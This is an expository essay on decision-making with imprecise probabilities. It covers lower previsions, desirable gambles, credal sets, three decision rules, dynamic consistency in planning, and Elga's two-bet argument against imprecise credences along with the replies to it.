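# Dynamic consistency for planning agents with imprecise probabilities

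## Sets of probabilities, desirable gambles and consistent plans

Imprecise probability models represent the beliefs of agents whose evidence does not single out one probability distribution. A standard Bayesian agent assigns each event one probability and chooses the option with the highest expected utility. An agent with imprecise beliefs instead holds a set of distributions or, in a closely related model, an incomplete list of the bets it would accept. Statisticians, economists, engineers and philosophers use these models.

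A Bayesian agent can make a plan, update by Bayes's rule as it learns, and find at each later point that the rest of the plan still looks best. An agent with a set of distributions may come to prefer an alternative to its original plan, even though nothing unforeseen has happened. Dynamic consistency means carrying out the plan that one judged best at the start. Much of the theory concerns which agents with imprecise probabilities can have this property and what they must give up to get it.

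### Why an agent might hold a set

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) opens with the question of how probable it is that global mean surface temperature will have risen by more than four degrees by 2080. It is hard to see what evidence could favour an answer of 0.75 over 0.7497. An agent with a single probability distribution has to take a position on such differences.

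The arbitrary choice of a single probability can change what the agent does. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, considers an agent who knows only that a coin's chance of heads is between 28% and 70%. The agent's options include a bet that pays 4 on heads, a bet that pays 4 on tails, and a mixed bet that pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails. If the agent picks a probability of heads below 2/5, the bet on tails has the highest expected value. Between 2/5 and 2/3 the mixed bet is best, and above 2/3 the bet on heads is best. Each range includes probabilities consistent with what the agent knows, so the decision depends on which one the agent arbitrarily picks.

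Another reason has to do with preference. The usual derivations of precise probability assume that an agent can rank any two options, but an agent may be undecided between A and B, which differs from being indifferent. The difference shows in behaviour when A is slightly improved. An indifferent agent will then choose A, while an undecided one may remain just as undecided. This distinction is a reply to a critic who may call the assumption harmless because the agent has to choose something in the end and its choice shows what it prefers.

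The philosopher Isaac Levi distinguished two situations that a set of distributions can describe. In the first, the agent has a definite degree of belief but cannot introspect or report it exactly. In the second, the agent has no definite degree of belief. Levi thought the second was the interesting one, and it raises the hardest puzzles about planning because there is no hidden distribution to settle what the agent should have done.

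### Gambles and prices

Someone will draw a blue, green or red ball from an urn. A gamble is a payoff that depends on which state of the world is true. Martin (2022), in *Imprecise-Probabilistic Foundations of Statistics*, uses two gambles, f and g. Gamble f pays 0 if the ball is blue, 10 if green and 5 if red, while g pays 9, 0 and 5 respectively. Payoffs are in units of linear utility, which means each additional unit is worth the same to the agent. Money has this property only when the stakes are small relative to the agent's wealth. For that reason, Miranda, in *A survey of the theory of coherent lower previsions*, presents the same urn to a game-show contestant who has already won 50,000 euros.

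The lower prevision L(X) of a gamble X is the supremum of the prices the agent commits to paying for X. The agent will buy X at any price below L(X), but the definition leaves open whether it will buy at exactly L(X). The upper prevision U(X) is the infimum of the prices at which it commits to selling X. Selling X is the same transaction as buying −X, so U(X) = −L(−X). Bruno de Finetti, who founded the betting approach to subjective probability, assumed that the two prices coincide in a single fair price. The imprecise theory allows L(X) to be lower than U(X), and the agent has no commitment to buy or sell at prices between them.

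Suppose the agent sets L(f) = 5 and L(g) = 6. Then it will buy both for a total of 11, or slightly less. The table shows the result.

| Transaction | Blue | Green | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| f | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| g | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Buy f at 5 | −5 | 5 | 0 |
| Buy g at 4 | 5 | −4 | 1 |
| Buy f at 5 and g at 6 | −2 | −1 | −1 |
| Buy f at 5 and g at 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The two gambles together return at most 10, so the agent loses whichever ball is drawn. A combination of accepted transactions that loses in every state is called a sure loss. With L(g) = 4, buying f and g cannot produce a sure loss in any quantities, because buying f at 5 breaks even on red and buying g at 4 gains on red.

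### The axioms of desirability

One can also start from bets. A gamble is desirable if the agent prefers it to receiving nothing. In *Sets of Desirable Gambles and Credal Sets*, Couso and Moral (2009) call a set D of desirable gambles coherent when it satisfies four axioms.

1. The zero gamble is not in D. It is the same thing as receiving nothing, so the agent cannot prefer it to nothing.
2. Every gamble that never loses and gains in at least one state is in D. Taking it is free, whatever the agent believes about the urn.
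3. If X is in D and c is a positive number, cX is in D. Utility is linear, so a change of stakes changes how much the agent wins or loses and leaves the balance between winning and losing alone.
4. If X and Y are in D, so is X + Y. The agent would take each on its own, and with linear utility, holding one does not make the other less attractive.

The ban on losing bets follows from axioms 1, 2 and 4. If a gamble X loses in some state and gains in none, then −X is in D by axiom 2. If X were in D too, their sum, the zero gamble, would be in D by axiom 4, which contradicts axiom 1.

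The approach depends most on Axioms 3 and 4, which both assume linear utility. *Imprecise probabilities and belief functions* (Miranda, 2025) lists this assumption among the approach's drawbacks because it does not always hold. Someone who would risk a tenth of her savings on each of two bets may sensibly refuse ten such bets at once. The axioms are hard to fault for small stakes, and they allow the agent to have no view on many gambles.

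The lower prevision L(X) is the supremum of the prices μ for which X − μ is in D. For gambles that can be freely added and scaled, coherent prices are those with L(X) at least as large as the smallest payoff of X, L(cX) = cL(X) for positive c, and L(X + Y) ≥ L(X) + L(Y). The last inequality can be strict because two gambles may hedge each other. In the urn example, f + g never pays less than 9, and L(f + g) = 9.5, although L(f) + L(g) = 9.

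Peter Williams gave the first full axiomatic treatment along these lines in 1975. According to Zaffalon and Miranda (2015), in *Desirability and the birth of incomplete preferences*, it went largely unnoticed until Peter Walley built his 1991 theory on it. Walley added the requirement of conglomerability (a gamble acceptable given every possible observation must be acceptable outright), which makes no difference when there are finitely many possibilities. Levi's work, brought together in his 1980 book, started from sets of probabilities rather than from prices and supplied one of the decision rules described below.

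### From prices to probabilities

A credal set is the set of distributions an agent treats as admissible. To turn prices into a credal set, keep every distribution under which each gamble has an expected value at least equal to its price. With b, n and r for the probabilities of blue, green and red, the prices 5 and 4 give

10n + 5r ≥ 5 and 9b + 5r ≥ 4.

Since b + n + r = 1, the first inequality reduces to n ≥ b. An agent that will pay 5 for f therefore only has to regard green as at least as probable as blue, and need not be sure that there are no blue balls. The second inequality reduces to 5b + r ≥ 4n. The probabilities that satisfy both inequalities form a four-sided region whose corners, in the order blue, green, red, are (0, 0, 1), (0, 0.2, 0.8), (4/9, 5/9, 0) and (0.5, 0.5, 0). The smallest expected value of f over these corners is 5 and that of g is 4, which are the agent's original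 prices.

Prices avoid sure loss exactly when at least one distribution satisfies all the inequalities. No distribution does so for the prices 5 and 6, because adding the two inequalities gives 9b + 10n + 10r ≥ 11, and the left side cannot exceed 10.

Coherence of prices is a stronger condition that also excludes prices more cautious than the agent's other prices justify. Suppose the agent says it will sell g only for more than 6. Selling g at 5 yields −4, 5 and 0 in the three states. Buying f at 5, which the agent already accepts, yields −5, 5 and 0. Selling g at 5 is at least as good in every state, so by its own standards the agent should sell g at any price above 5. Its price of 6 does not expose it to a sure loss, but the agent has failed to see that its willingness to buy f at 5 commits it to selling g for less than 6.

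Natural extension is the procedure that works out these commitments. It gives the smallest coherent set of commitments that follows from the ones an agent has stated. For stated prices L(X₁), …, L(Xₖ) and a new gamble h, the natural extension L(h) is the solution of a linear programme:

maximise μ over μ and λ₁, …, λₖ ≥ 0, subject to

μ + λ₁(X₁(ω) − L(X₁)) + … + λₖ(Xₖ(ω) − L(Xₖ)) ≤ h(ω) in every state ω.

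Each λ is a quantity of a purchase the agent already accepts. If buying h at μ does at least as well in every state as some bundle of those purchases, the agent has to accept μ too, and the programme finds the highest such μ. (When the stated prices allow a sure loss, there is no highest μ. Any price for h can then be matched by a large enough multiple of the losing bundle.)

Take h to be a bet that pays 1 if the ball is not blue, so that its lower prevision is the lower probability of "not blue". The constraints are

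- blue: μ − 5λ₁ + 5λ₂ ≤ 0
- green: μ + 5λ₁ − 4λ₂ ≤ 1
- red: μ + λ₂ ≤ 1.

Adding the first two gives 2μ + λ₂ ≤ 1, so μ cannot exceed 0.5. Setting λ₁ = 0.1 and λ₂ = 0 reaches this bound. A tenth of the purchase of f yields −0.5, 0.5 and 0, while paying 0.5 for the bet on "not blue" yields −0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, which is never worse and is better on red. The agent's price for f therefore commits it to a lower probability of 0.5 for "not blue", even though it has said nothing about the probability of blue.

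The credal set gives the same answer. There n ≥ b, and b and n add up to at most 1, so b is at most 0.5 and "not blue" has probability at least 0.5. The corner (0.5, 0.5, 0) attains this bound. The two answers agree by linear programming duality, because minimising the expected value of h over the credal set is the dual of the programme above. In other problems the answer depends on the price of g. Miranda offers his contestant a third prize that pays, in thousands of euros, 4 on blue, 2 on green and 3 on red. Its natural extension is 2.8, which can be found either by buying a fifth of g or from the corner (0, 0.2, 0.8).

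Stating everything as probabilities of events would lose information, though it would be simpler. The distribution (0.5, 0, 0.5) falls within this credal set's lower and upper probabilities for every event, yet under it f is worth only 2.5. An agent that recorded only event probabilities could therefore no longer justify its willingness to pay 5.

### Learning something

Let B be an event the agent may observe, and let I_B be 1 in the states where B is true and 0 elsewhere. The gamble I_B(X − μ) is a called-off purchase: the agent pays μ for X if B turns out true, and otherwise the deal is void. When L(B) is positive, the generalised Bayes rule sets the conditional price L(X | B) equal to the one number μ that solves

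L( I_B (X − μ) ) = 0.

The same number results from conditioning every distribution in the credal set on B by the ordinary Bayes rule and taking the smallest expected value of X. Other update rules for credal sets exist, but only this one follows from coherence.

Coherence alone gives a price for a called-off deal made now. Deriving the price the agent will pay later, once it has seen B, requires a further assumption, which Walley called the updating principle. Under this principle, the agent accepts the called-off version of a gamble if and only if it now accepts the gamble on condition that it later observes B. Someone could satisfy every axiom above and still reject this principle.

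In the urn, "not blue" has lower probability 0.5, so the rule applies. Given "not blue", the lower prevision of f is still 5, but that of g drops from 4 to 0. The drop comes from the distribution (4/9, 5/9, 0), which gives red probability 0 and so makes green certain once blue is ruled out.

When L(B) is zero, the equation no longer determines a unique price. This happens when B is "not red", since the credal set includes the distribution on which red is certain. The equation for f is then L(I_B(f − μ)) = 0, which every μ up to 5 solves, and coherence allows any conditional price for f from 0 to 5. The lowest and most cautious price, the vacuous one, is the worst payoff of f within B, which is 0 here. The highest comes from regular extension, which discards the distributions that give B probability zero and conditions the rest, and it is 5 here.

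The credal set does not determine which of these two holds, but a set of desirable gambles can. Buying f at 5 has a net payoff of zero on red, so it is the same deal as buying f at 5 with the deal called off on red. If D contains f − 5, the agent must value f at 5 given "not red". If D contains f − 5 only with some small bonus added, the deal may be acceptable only because of the bonus on red, and the agent may offer nothing. Couso and Moral prove that regular extension follows if the agent accepts X whenever X would be desirable with any bonus added, however small, and −X would not.

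### Three ways to choose

Often neither of two options is preferred to the other under desirability, but the agent still has to act. In *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues compare three decision rules on a small example. There are two states, and the probability of the first lies anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75. The agent can bet on either state or take a sure 0.4. A bet pays 1 if it wins and 0 if it loses.

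Under maximin, the agent takes the option whose smallest expected value over the credal set is largest. Each bet has a smallest expected value of 0.25, so the agent takes the sure 0.4. Under E-admissibility, Levi's rule, the agent may take any option that is best under at least one distribution in the set. Whatever the probability of the first state, one of the bets has an expected value of at least 0.5, so the sure 0.4 is never best and the agent may take only the bets. Maximality, which Walley favoured, permits any option that no alternative beats under every distribution in the set. Here no option beats another under every distribution, so the agent may take any of the three.

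The verdict on the sure sum is easier to understand if the agent can toss a fair coin to decide which bet to place. That mixed option is worth 0.5 under every distribution, which is more than 0.4, so maximality then rules out the sure sum as well. Walley proved that maximality and E-admissibility agree whenever the agent can randomise freely over its options and the credal set is closed and convex.

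Maximin has the practical advantage that it usually picks a single option. Its drawback, according to Troffaes, is that it lacks a link between evidence and choice that the other two rules have. Under those rules, making the agent's beliefs more precise can remove permissible options but never add them. Maximin and maximality also compare two options differently. Under maximality, the agent evaluates X − Y, so whatever X and Y have in common cancels out. Under maximin, it evaluates X and Y separately, each at its own worst distribution, and the common part can affect which distribution that is.

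None of the three rules leads to a sure loss if the agent accepts a gamble only when its rule selects that gamble alone over not betting. Schervish and colleagues give the argument. Suppose some finite collection of accepted gambles adds up to a loss in every state. The sum then has a negative expected value under any distribution in the credal set, so at least one of the gambles does too, and none of the rules would have selected that gamble alone over not betting. This argument applies to choices that the agent makes one by one with fixed beliefs, and does not cover what happens when the agent plans ahead and learns on the way.

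### A plan in two stages

Suppose the agent owns g and holds the credal set from the urn. It can sell g at once for 3.5. If it waits, an announcer will reveal whether the ball is blue, and the agent may then swap g for a sure 3. If the ball is blue, it will keep g and collect 9. We still have to determine what it does after hearing "not blue".

| Plan | Blue | Green | Red | Smallest expected value at the start | Smallest expected value after "not blue" |
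|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sell at once | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | – |
| Wait, then keep g | 9 | 0 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Wait, then swap unless blue | 9 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

A maximin agent initially judges "wait, then keep g" to be the best plan. But after it learns "not blue" and updates by the generalised Bayes rule, it prefers to swap, because it now values swapping at 3 and keeping g at 0.

The reason is that the announcement removes a hedge. At the start, the distributions that make green likely also make blue fairly likely, and g pays 9 on blue. That payoff raises the expected value of g under the distributions where it would otherwise be lowest. After the announcement, the agent can no longer receive the 9, so it assesses g by its green and red payoffs alone. This is consequentialism in the narrow sense that matters here, which means choosing at each point only by what can still happen. *Dynamic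 consistency and decision making under vacuous belief* (2012) quotes the philosopher Edward McClennen's description of dynamic consistency as "consistency between planned choice and actual choice". In this tree, a maximin agent that updates by the generalised Bayes rule can be both consequentialist and dynamically consistent only by giving up its best plan.

A myopic agent does not foresee its later choices. It turns down 3.5 because it expects to keep g, then swaps g for a sure 3 when it hears "not blue". A sophisticated agent plans around its predicted later choices. It sees that it would swap, concludes that waiting is worth only 3, and sells for 3.5. It carries out every plan it makes, but only because it rules out the plan with the highest value, which it predicts it would not follow. A resolute agent waits and keeps g because that was the plan. It secures the value of 4, but the objection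 is that on hearing "not blue" it passes up a sure 3 for a gamble that, for all it knows, is certain to pay nothing. The reply is that the value of 4 belonged to the plan as a whole, so an agent can secure it only by committing to complete the plan.

The sophisticated agent uses backward induction, working from the last choice back to the first. *Normal form backward induction for decision trees with coherent lower previsions* (2011) shows that under maximin this method can miss every optimal plan, as it does here. Maximality avoids this problem. If X beats Y after some event, then a plan that leads to X there beats an otherwise identical plan that leads to Y, because the parts they share cancel in the difference. In the urn tree, a maximality agent may keep or swap, both at the start and after "not blue", so it can carry out either plan without changing its mind, though its permissiveness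 brings other dangers. One repair for maximin is to require a rectangular credal set, which combines every admissible one-step distribution with every other, so that the worst case for the whole plan is made up of the worst cases at each step.

### Four ways to fail

Writers on this subject often use "inconsistent" for several problems at once. Separating them is useful because fixing one may not fix another.

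A sure loss is the failure at prices 5 and 6. The agent ends up below where it started, whatever the state.

An agent forgoes a sure gain when it follows a sequence of permitted choices that leaves it worse off in every state than another sequence it could have chosen. This is milder than a sure loss because the agent need not lose anything. The lower probability of "not blue" is 0.5 and the upper probability is 1, so maximality permits the agent to refuse to pay 0.7 for a bet that pays 1 on "not blue", and then to refuse to sell the same bet for 0.8. Making both trades would have earned it 0.1 for certain.

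The myopic agent in the tree abandons a plan. This is not in itself a sure loss, since swapping does better than keeping g if the ball is green. But it leaves the agent open to exploitation. Suppose that at the start someone offers the agent a contract paying 9.2 on blue and 3.2 otherwise, in return for g. The contract's smallest expected value is 3.2. The agent still expects to keep g, which it values at 4, so it declines. If the ball is blue, it collects 9. If it hears "not blue", it swaps g for 3. Either way it ends up with 0.2 less than the contract would have paid, so it has forgone a sure gain.

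The sophisticated agent avoids that trap but can fall into another. Suppose it can pay 0.5 to cancel the announcement and will still be offered the swap of g for 3. Uninformed, it would keep g, which is worth 3.5 after the fee. Informed, it would swap and get 3. The agent therefore pays to avoid free information, which an expected-utility maximiser with a single distribution never has reason to do in a problem like this. Its payoffs are 8.5, −0.5 and 4.5, whereas hearing the news and keeping g anyway would have paid 9, 0 and 5, which is 0.5 more in every state. Whether this too counts as a forgone sure gain depends on whether the agent could have chosen to hear the news and keep g. A resolute agent would say that it could. The sophisticated agent replies that it knows it would have swapped on hearing "not blue", and that a plan it would not have followed was never open to it.

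## Two bets offered one after the other

In the urn example, an agent that refuses to buy a bet on "not blue" for 0.7 and then refuses to sell it for 0.8 passes up a sure gain of 0.1. Peter Hammond raised this kind of problem with sequences of choices against Levi's rule in 1988. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, went further and concluded that a perfectly rational agent never has imprecise beliefs.

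His case needs two bets on one proposition H, for instance that it will rain tomorrow.

- Bet A loses 10 if H is true and wins 15 otherwise.
- Bet B wins 15 if H is true and loses 10 otherwise.

The agent accepts or refuses A, then immediately accepts or refuses B. It knows from the start that both offers are coming. It cares only about money, values each unit equally, and learns nothing about H between the offers. If it takes both bets, it wins one and loses the other, for a guaranteed net gain of 5.

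An agent with a single probability p for H values A at 15 − 25p and B at 25p − 10. It wants A when p is below 0.6 and B when p is above 0.4. Every p satisfies at least one of these conditions, so a precise agent never has reason to refuse both bets. It may refuse one, however. At p = 0.7, B alone has an expected value of 7.5, while taking both bets guarantees only 5.

Now give the agent a credal set in which the probability of H runs from 0.1 to 0.8.

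| Bets taken | If H | If not H | Smallest expected value | Largest expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| A only | −10 | 15 | −5 | 12.5 |
| B only | 15 | −10 | −7.5 | 10 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The difficulty comes from splitting the choice in two. If the agent picked one of these rows in a single choice, maximality would exclude "neither", because taking both is better under every distribution. A maximin agent would take both, because the smallest value for taking both is 5, higher than the smallest value in any other row.

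### What the agent may do at each offer

Under maximality, the agent at the second offer compares having B with not having it, and whatever it did about A cancels out. The expected value of B may be anything from −7.5 to 10, so the agent may refuse B. At the first offer, suppose the agent expects to make the same choice about B whether or not it takes A. Then taking A changes its total by exactly A's payoff, whose expected value may also be negative or positive. The agent may therefore refuse A too and end up with nothing.

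A myopic maximin agent, which judges each bet alone, does worse. It *must* refuse both, because each bet's lowest expected value is negative and refusing is worth zero.

A maximin agent that looks ahead and counts its total winnings behaves differently. If it has taken A, adding B guarantees a total of 5, while holding A alone could be worth as little as −5, so it will take B. If it has refused A, B could be worth as little as −7.5, so it will refuse B. The first offer is therefore a choice between a certain 5 and a certain 0, so the agent takes A and then B.

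Elga originally listed a version of maximin among the rules that allow an agent to refuse both bets. Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, withdrew this claim, crediting Teddy Seidenfeld, Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich, and accepted that his argument does not work against the rule. He added that the rule has a different drawback, since a maximin agent will sometimes pay to avoid relevant information, as the sophisticated agent in the urn tree did.

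In *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, Chandler proves that the result holds for every range, not just 0.1 to 0.8. Let a be the lowest probability of H in the credal set. If a is above 0.4, B has a positive expected value under every distribution, so an agent that refuses A will take B. If a is 0.4 or less, refusing A has a minimum expected value of at most 0, while taking A has a minimum of at least 5, because the agent can always add B. The agent therefore takes A. The proof assumes that the agent knows its own beliefs, is certain that they will not change and that it will choose rationally at the second offer, and will remember what it did at the first. Chandler also shows that, under the same assumptions, an agent that follows E-admissibility or maximality may still refuse both.

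### A forgone gain and a loss

The agent that refuses both bets has not suffered a sure loss, since the person offering them has made no money from it. One might conclude that the failure is harmless.

Suppose the agent starts out owning both bets, which together are worth a certain 5. Someone offers to take A from it for a fee of 1. Accepting changes the agent's expected total by between −13.5 and 4, so maximality permits it to pay. Someone then offers to take B for another fee of 1. Accepting this offer changes the expected total by between −11 and 6.5, so maximality again permits it to pay. If the agent accepts both offers, it turns a certain 5 into a certain −2 through permitted steps. Maximality therefore allows an agent to give up the gain when it already owns the bets, as well as to pass it up when it starts with nothing.

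The agent can protect itself from a sure loss by keeping what it has unless an alternative is better under every distribution. But this rule also makes it refuse A and then B every time, so in every state it ends up with 5 less than it could have had.

Some defenders of imprecise beliefs accept this. Elga reports that Levi saw no obligation to use the same distribution for both decisions. Seidenfeld recalled hearing that General George Marshall defined a coward as someone who would take neither side of a bet at odds of 1:2. Seidenfeld commented that cowards may be rational. Elga admits that he has no further argument against these defenders. He asks the reader to imagine the agent vividly and agree that it has gone wrong.

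### The argument laid out

In *A forward looking decision rule for imprecise credences*, Sud (2013) reconstructs Elga's reasoning as a set of constraints on decision rules. The reconstruction is as follows.

1. If a perfectly rational agent can have imprecise beliefs, there is an acceptable rule for choosing on the basis of them.
2. Under an acceptable rule, an agent that knows both offers are coming may not refuse both.
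3. Under an acceptable rule, an agent with imprecise beliefs does not simply bet as some precise agent would.
4. Under an acceptable rule, an agent that has refused A faces the same requirements about B as an agent that was only ever offered B.
5. No rule meets all of these conditions.

So a perfectly rational agent has precise beliefs, though Elga leaves open whether two people with the same evidence could rationally hold different precise probabilities.

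The ban on imitating a precise agent targets proposals such as the midpoint rule, under which an agent with the range 0.1 to 0.8 bets as if the probability were 0.45. Such an agent would have to set a price of exactly 45 on a ticket that pays 100 if H is true. Elga argues that evidence too thin to fix a probability of 0.45 is also too thin to fix that price. The rule has a worse defect, which Sarah Moss pointed out to Elga and which he reports in the errata. An agent who follows it may not bet as any precise agent would. Suppose exactly one of three outcomes will happen. One has probability 0.6 and the other two have 0.2 each, but the agent doesn't know which is which. Each outcome then has a range from 0.2 to 0.6 and a midpoint of 0.4. The agent will pay almost 1.2 for three tickets, one on each outcome, that together pay 1, so this time it is sure to lose money.

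Elga defends the requirement of equal treatment with the example of Sally, who cares only about money and has very imprecise beliefs about rain. She is offered B in two situations, one in which she has already refused A and one in which she was never offered A. Taking or refusing B has the same monetary consequences in both situations, and her beliefs about rain are the same. Elga concludes that Sally cannot be required to take B in one situation and free to refuse it in the other.

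This rules out two natural repairs, because both treat Sally differently in the two situations. Under the first, an agent that refuses A forms a plan to take B and then has to follow it. Under the second, each refusal is permissible but refusing both bets is not. Someone might reply that refusing B would break Sally's plan. Elga answers that if breaking plans bothers her, she cares about something other than money, contrary to the set-up. If it doesn't, he thinks a bare rule against breaking plans is no more plausible than one against breaking mirrors.

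A third repair changes her beliefs instead. When she refuses A, her range narrows to 0.6 to 0.8, and she must then accept B. This passes the test of equal treatment, since her beliefs now differ between the two situations, but she has changed her mind about the weather without any evidence. For example, someone who could reasonably wear either a rain poncho or a suede jacket would become confident of rain by putting on the poncho.

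### Which premise to give up

Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that an agent with imprecise beliefs can choose reasonably without them. Chandler questions the claim that an agent may not refuse both bets. The familiar ban on choosing an option when another is better in every state doesn't cover this case, because the agent never chooses between taking both bets and taking neither. It decides whether to take A, and later whether to take B. A ban on refusing both therefore restricts a combination of choices and needs a separate defence.

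Even if the logic allows an agent to refuse both bets, doing so still looks unwise. Most people would find it silly to turn down a guaranteed gain of 5 that they could see coming, and several of Elga's critics agree with him on this.

Sud reports that Jonathan Weisberg objects to inferring a flaw in an agent's beliefs from a flaw in its choices. When an agent with precise beliefs can be led into a sure loss, its beliefs commit it to regarding a plainly unfair set of bets as fair. An agent with imprecise beliefs is often undecided about whether a bet is fair, so its refusals don't express commitments that could contradict one another. On this view, Elga has found a problem with how to act on imprecise beliefs, but the beliefs themselves may not be at fault.

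Moss suggests that an agent with a credal set acts by identifying with one distribution in it. The agent can switch to another, but rarely, so it will normally use the same distribution to evaluate two offers made in quick succession. No single distribution recommends refusing both. Moss allows that an agent that changes its mind between the offers may refuse both without being irrational. Elga's set-up is meant to exclude such a change by giving the agent neither time nor reason to reconsider.

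### Predicting one's own choice

The maximin reply works only if the agent can predict at the first offer what it will do at the second. Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, denies that agents with imprecise beliefs can normally do this. Suppose an agent's probabilities for H range from 0.1 to 0.8, and it is offered a ticket that pays 1 if H is true. It would reliably buy the ticket at 0.05 and reliably refuse it at 0.9, but at 0.45 it might do either, depending on its mood or a coin toss. Mahtani considers this instability typical of imprecise belief. Once the agent has refused A, taking B means paying 10 to get 25 if H is true, which is like buying the ticket at 0.4. That price is well inside the unstable range, so the agent can't foresee its second choice and work backwards from it.

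The maximin reply still answers Elga's claim that *no* rule avoids his problem, since an ideal agent that follows maximin, and knows that it does, is a counterexample. But it doesn't explain why ordinary people, whose betting is unstable, would still not refuse both bets, which is the explanation Mahtani wants. According to Mahtani, Elga's own view does no better, because if rational agents always bet as though they had precise probabilities, then nearly everyone is irrational nearly all the time, in the everyday sense of the word.

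Sud bases a rule on the idea that an agent that can't predict its later choice may still be able to guard against it. He calls a sequence of choices admissible if it is best under at least one distribution in the credal set. An agent may choose an option only if it begins some admissible sequence. If later permitted choices could then lead to an inadmissible sequence, the agent may choose the option only if every alternative carries the same risk. In Elga's case, taking A is safe because "both" and "A only" are both admissible. Refusing A is not safe, since the agent might go on to refuse B. So the agent must take A, and may then take or refuse B. If B were offered first, it would have to take B. The rule doesn't depend on what happened earlier, so Sally gets equal treatment.

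A similar argument appeared in July 2026 on the Effective Altruism Forum, in a thread also titled *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*. A commenter called Michael argued that an agent that refuses A might end up refusing both bets, which is a dominated outcome, while an agent that takes A cannot. He compared the possible results and found that taking A is either better than refusing it in every state or incomparable with refusing it, so he ignored the incomparable cases and took A. He described this as backward induction that needs no commitment. The post's author objected that imprecise beliefs were supposed to leave A optional. Michael answered that they do when A is the only offer, but that Elga's agent faces a different problem.

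Michael is right that an agent with imprecise beliefs need not treat its decisions as unrelated, but backward induction alone does not require the agent to take A. Suppose the agent will take B with the same probability whether or not it takes A. Then taking A still adds −10 if H is true and 15 if not, so under maximality it is still optional. The requirement to take A comes from ignoring incomparable cases, which is a strong principle. Taking A is better in every state only if the agent would take B after taking A *and* would refuse B after refusing A. If the agent is 99% likely to take B either way, and the two dispositions are independent, the chance of this combination is about 1%, yet Michael's principle would require the agent to take A because of it.

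Sud proves that his rule avoids inadmissible sequences whenever an agent faces a finite series of two-way choices between bets on a single proposition. The rule can fail when a choice has three options. In his example, a contestant opens one of doors 1 to 3, then one of doors 4 to 6, and collects the sum of the amounts behind the two doors. The contestant's probability for H could be anything from 0 to 1. The table gives the totals if H is true and if it is false.

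| First door | Then door 4 | Then door 5 | Then door 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 / 1 | 5 / 9 | 11 / 7 |
| 2 | 9 / 6 | 1 / 14 | 7 / 12 |
| 3 | 12 / 3 | 4 / 11 | 10 / 9 |

At the second stage, each of doors 4, 5 and 6 is best under some distribution, so the contestant may open any of them. Doors 1 and 5 together pay less in both states than doors 2 and 6, as do doors 3 and 5. Doors 2 and 4 together pay less in both states than doors 3 and 6. So whichever door the contestant opens first, a permitted second choice can result in a pair that pays less in both states than another available pair. Neither Sud's rule nor Michael's argument helps here.

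### Letting past refusals count

The contestant could avoid this by remembering the first door. It would then never complete a sequence of choices if a sequence it passed up is better under every distribution. After opening door 1, it would not be allowed to open door 5. In Elga's case, an agent that has refused A would have to take B.

Seamus Bradley supplied Sud with another example. An agent can't decide between two bets. It must first add a small bonus to one of them and then choose which to take. If it adds the bonus to the first bet and then takes the second, it gets the second bet without the bonus it could have added to it. Looking ahead doesn't help, because both bets will still be permitted whichever one gets the bonus. Under a rule that takes history into account, the agent may add the bonus to either bet but then has to take that one.

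In 2023 Sami Petersen formally stated a choice rule of this kind for agents with incomplete preferences, which include agents that follow maximality with a credal set. If the agent knows the whole tree of choices and the tree is finite, it is guaranteed to finish with a sequence of choices that no other sequence beats. At least one such sequence exists because "better under every distribution" can't form a cycle. The agent picks a first option that leads towards such a sequence, and at each later point picks one that still does. It only has to remember its earlier choices, without predicting later ones. An agent that doesn't know what offers are coming has no such guarantee, because an early choice can leave it with only sequences that are worse than one it gave up.

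This rule breaks Elga's requirement of equal treatment, since Sally must take B after refusing A but not otherwise. Michael asked why it couldn't matter to Sally that refusing B would complete a dominated sequence. The post's author found it very counterintuitive that anything except money could matter to Sally. Michael also pointed out that precise probabilities are arbitrary too, since people reach them by picking numbers that happen to occur to them.

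Another reply to Elga is that the rule demands little. A resolute maximin agent in the urn tree has to keep g even when it would now prefer a sure 3, whereas Sally never has to act against a preference. B is permitted in both situations, and her history only settles a choice that her beliefs left open. Sud compares rules of this kind to sunk-cost reasoning, in which a past expense leads someone to do what they would otherwise reject, but Sally would not otherwise have to reject B. Elga can still correctly object that a fact which makes no difference to Sally's money has taken away one of her options.

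Mahtani thinks that rules about plans and sequences are at least the right kind of rule, because they allow erratic betting in general but require consistency when the choices belong together.

### Whether the agent now has precise beliefs

Cian Dorr complained that if an agent always acts on one distribution in its credal set, nothing explains how it differs from an agent with only that distribution. Lennertz (2022) likewise asks in what sense that distribution is not the person's precise credal state. A rule that takes account of past refusals may seem open to this complaint too.

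The complaint is weak after one refusal, because an agent that refuses A and takes B has acted as if its probability were at least 0.6, which still leaves the range from 0.6 to 0.8. A longer series of bets narrows the range much further. Suppose the agent knows that it will be offered one ticket on H at every price from 0.11 to 0.79, in steps of 0.01. If it bought a ticket at one price and refused a cheaper one, it could have had the same number of tickets for less money. So it has to buy every ticket below some cut-off and none above it. Its purchases then look like those of an agent whose probability is known to within 0.01.

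When the stakes differ, the rule can allow a combination of choices that no precise agent would make. Suppose the agent is offered a block of ten tickets at 0.30 each, to be bought together or not at all, and then a single ticket at 0.50. It refuses the block and buys the single ticket. A precise agent wouldn't do this, because refusing the block requires a probability of at most 0.3 and buying the single ticket requires one of at least 0.5. The rule allows it because no other combination is better for every probability of H between 0.1 and 0.8. This mismatch disappears if the agent can randomise over whole plans. Buying everything with probability 0.1, and nothing otherwise, has an expected payoff of 0.75 if H is true and −0.35 if not, which is better in both cases than the single ticket's 0.5 and −0.5.

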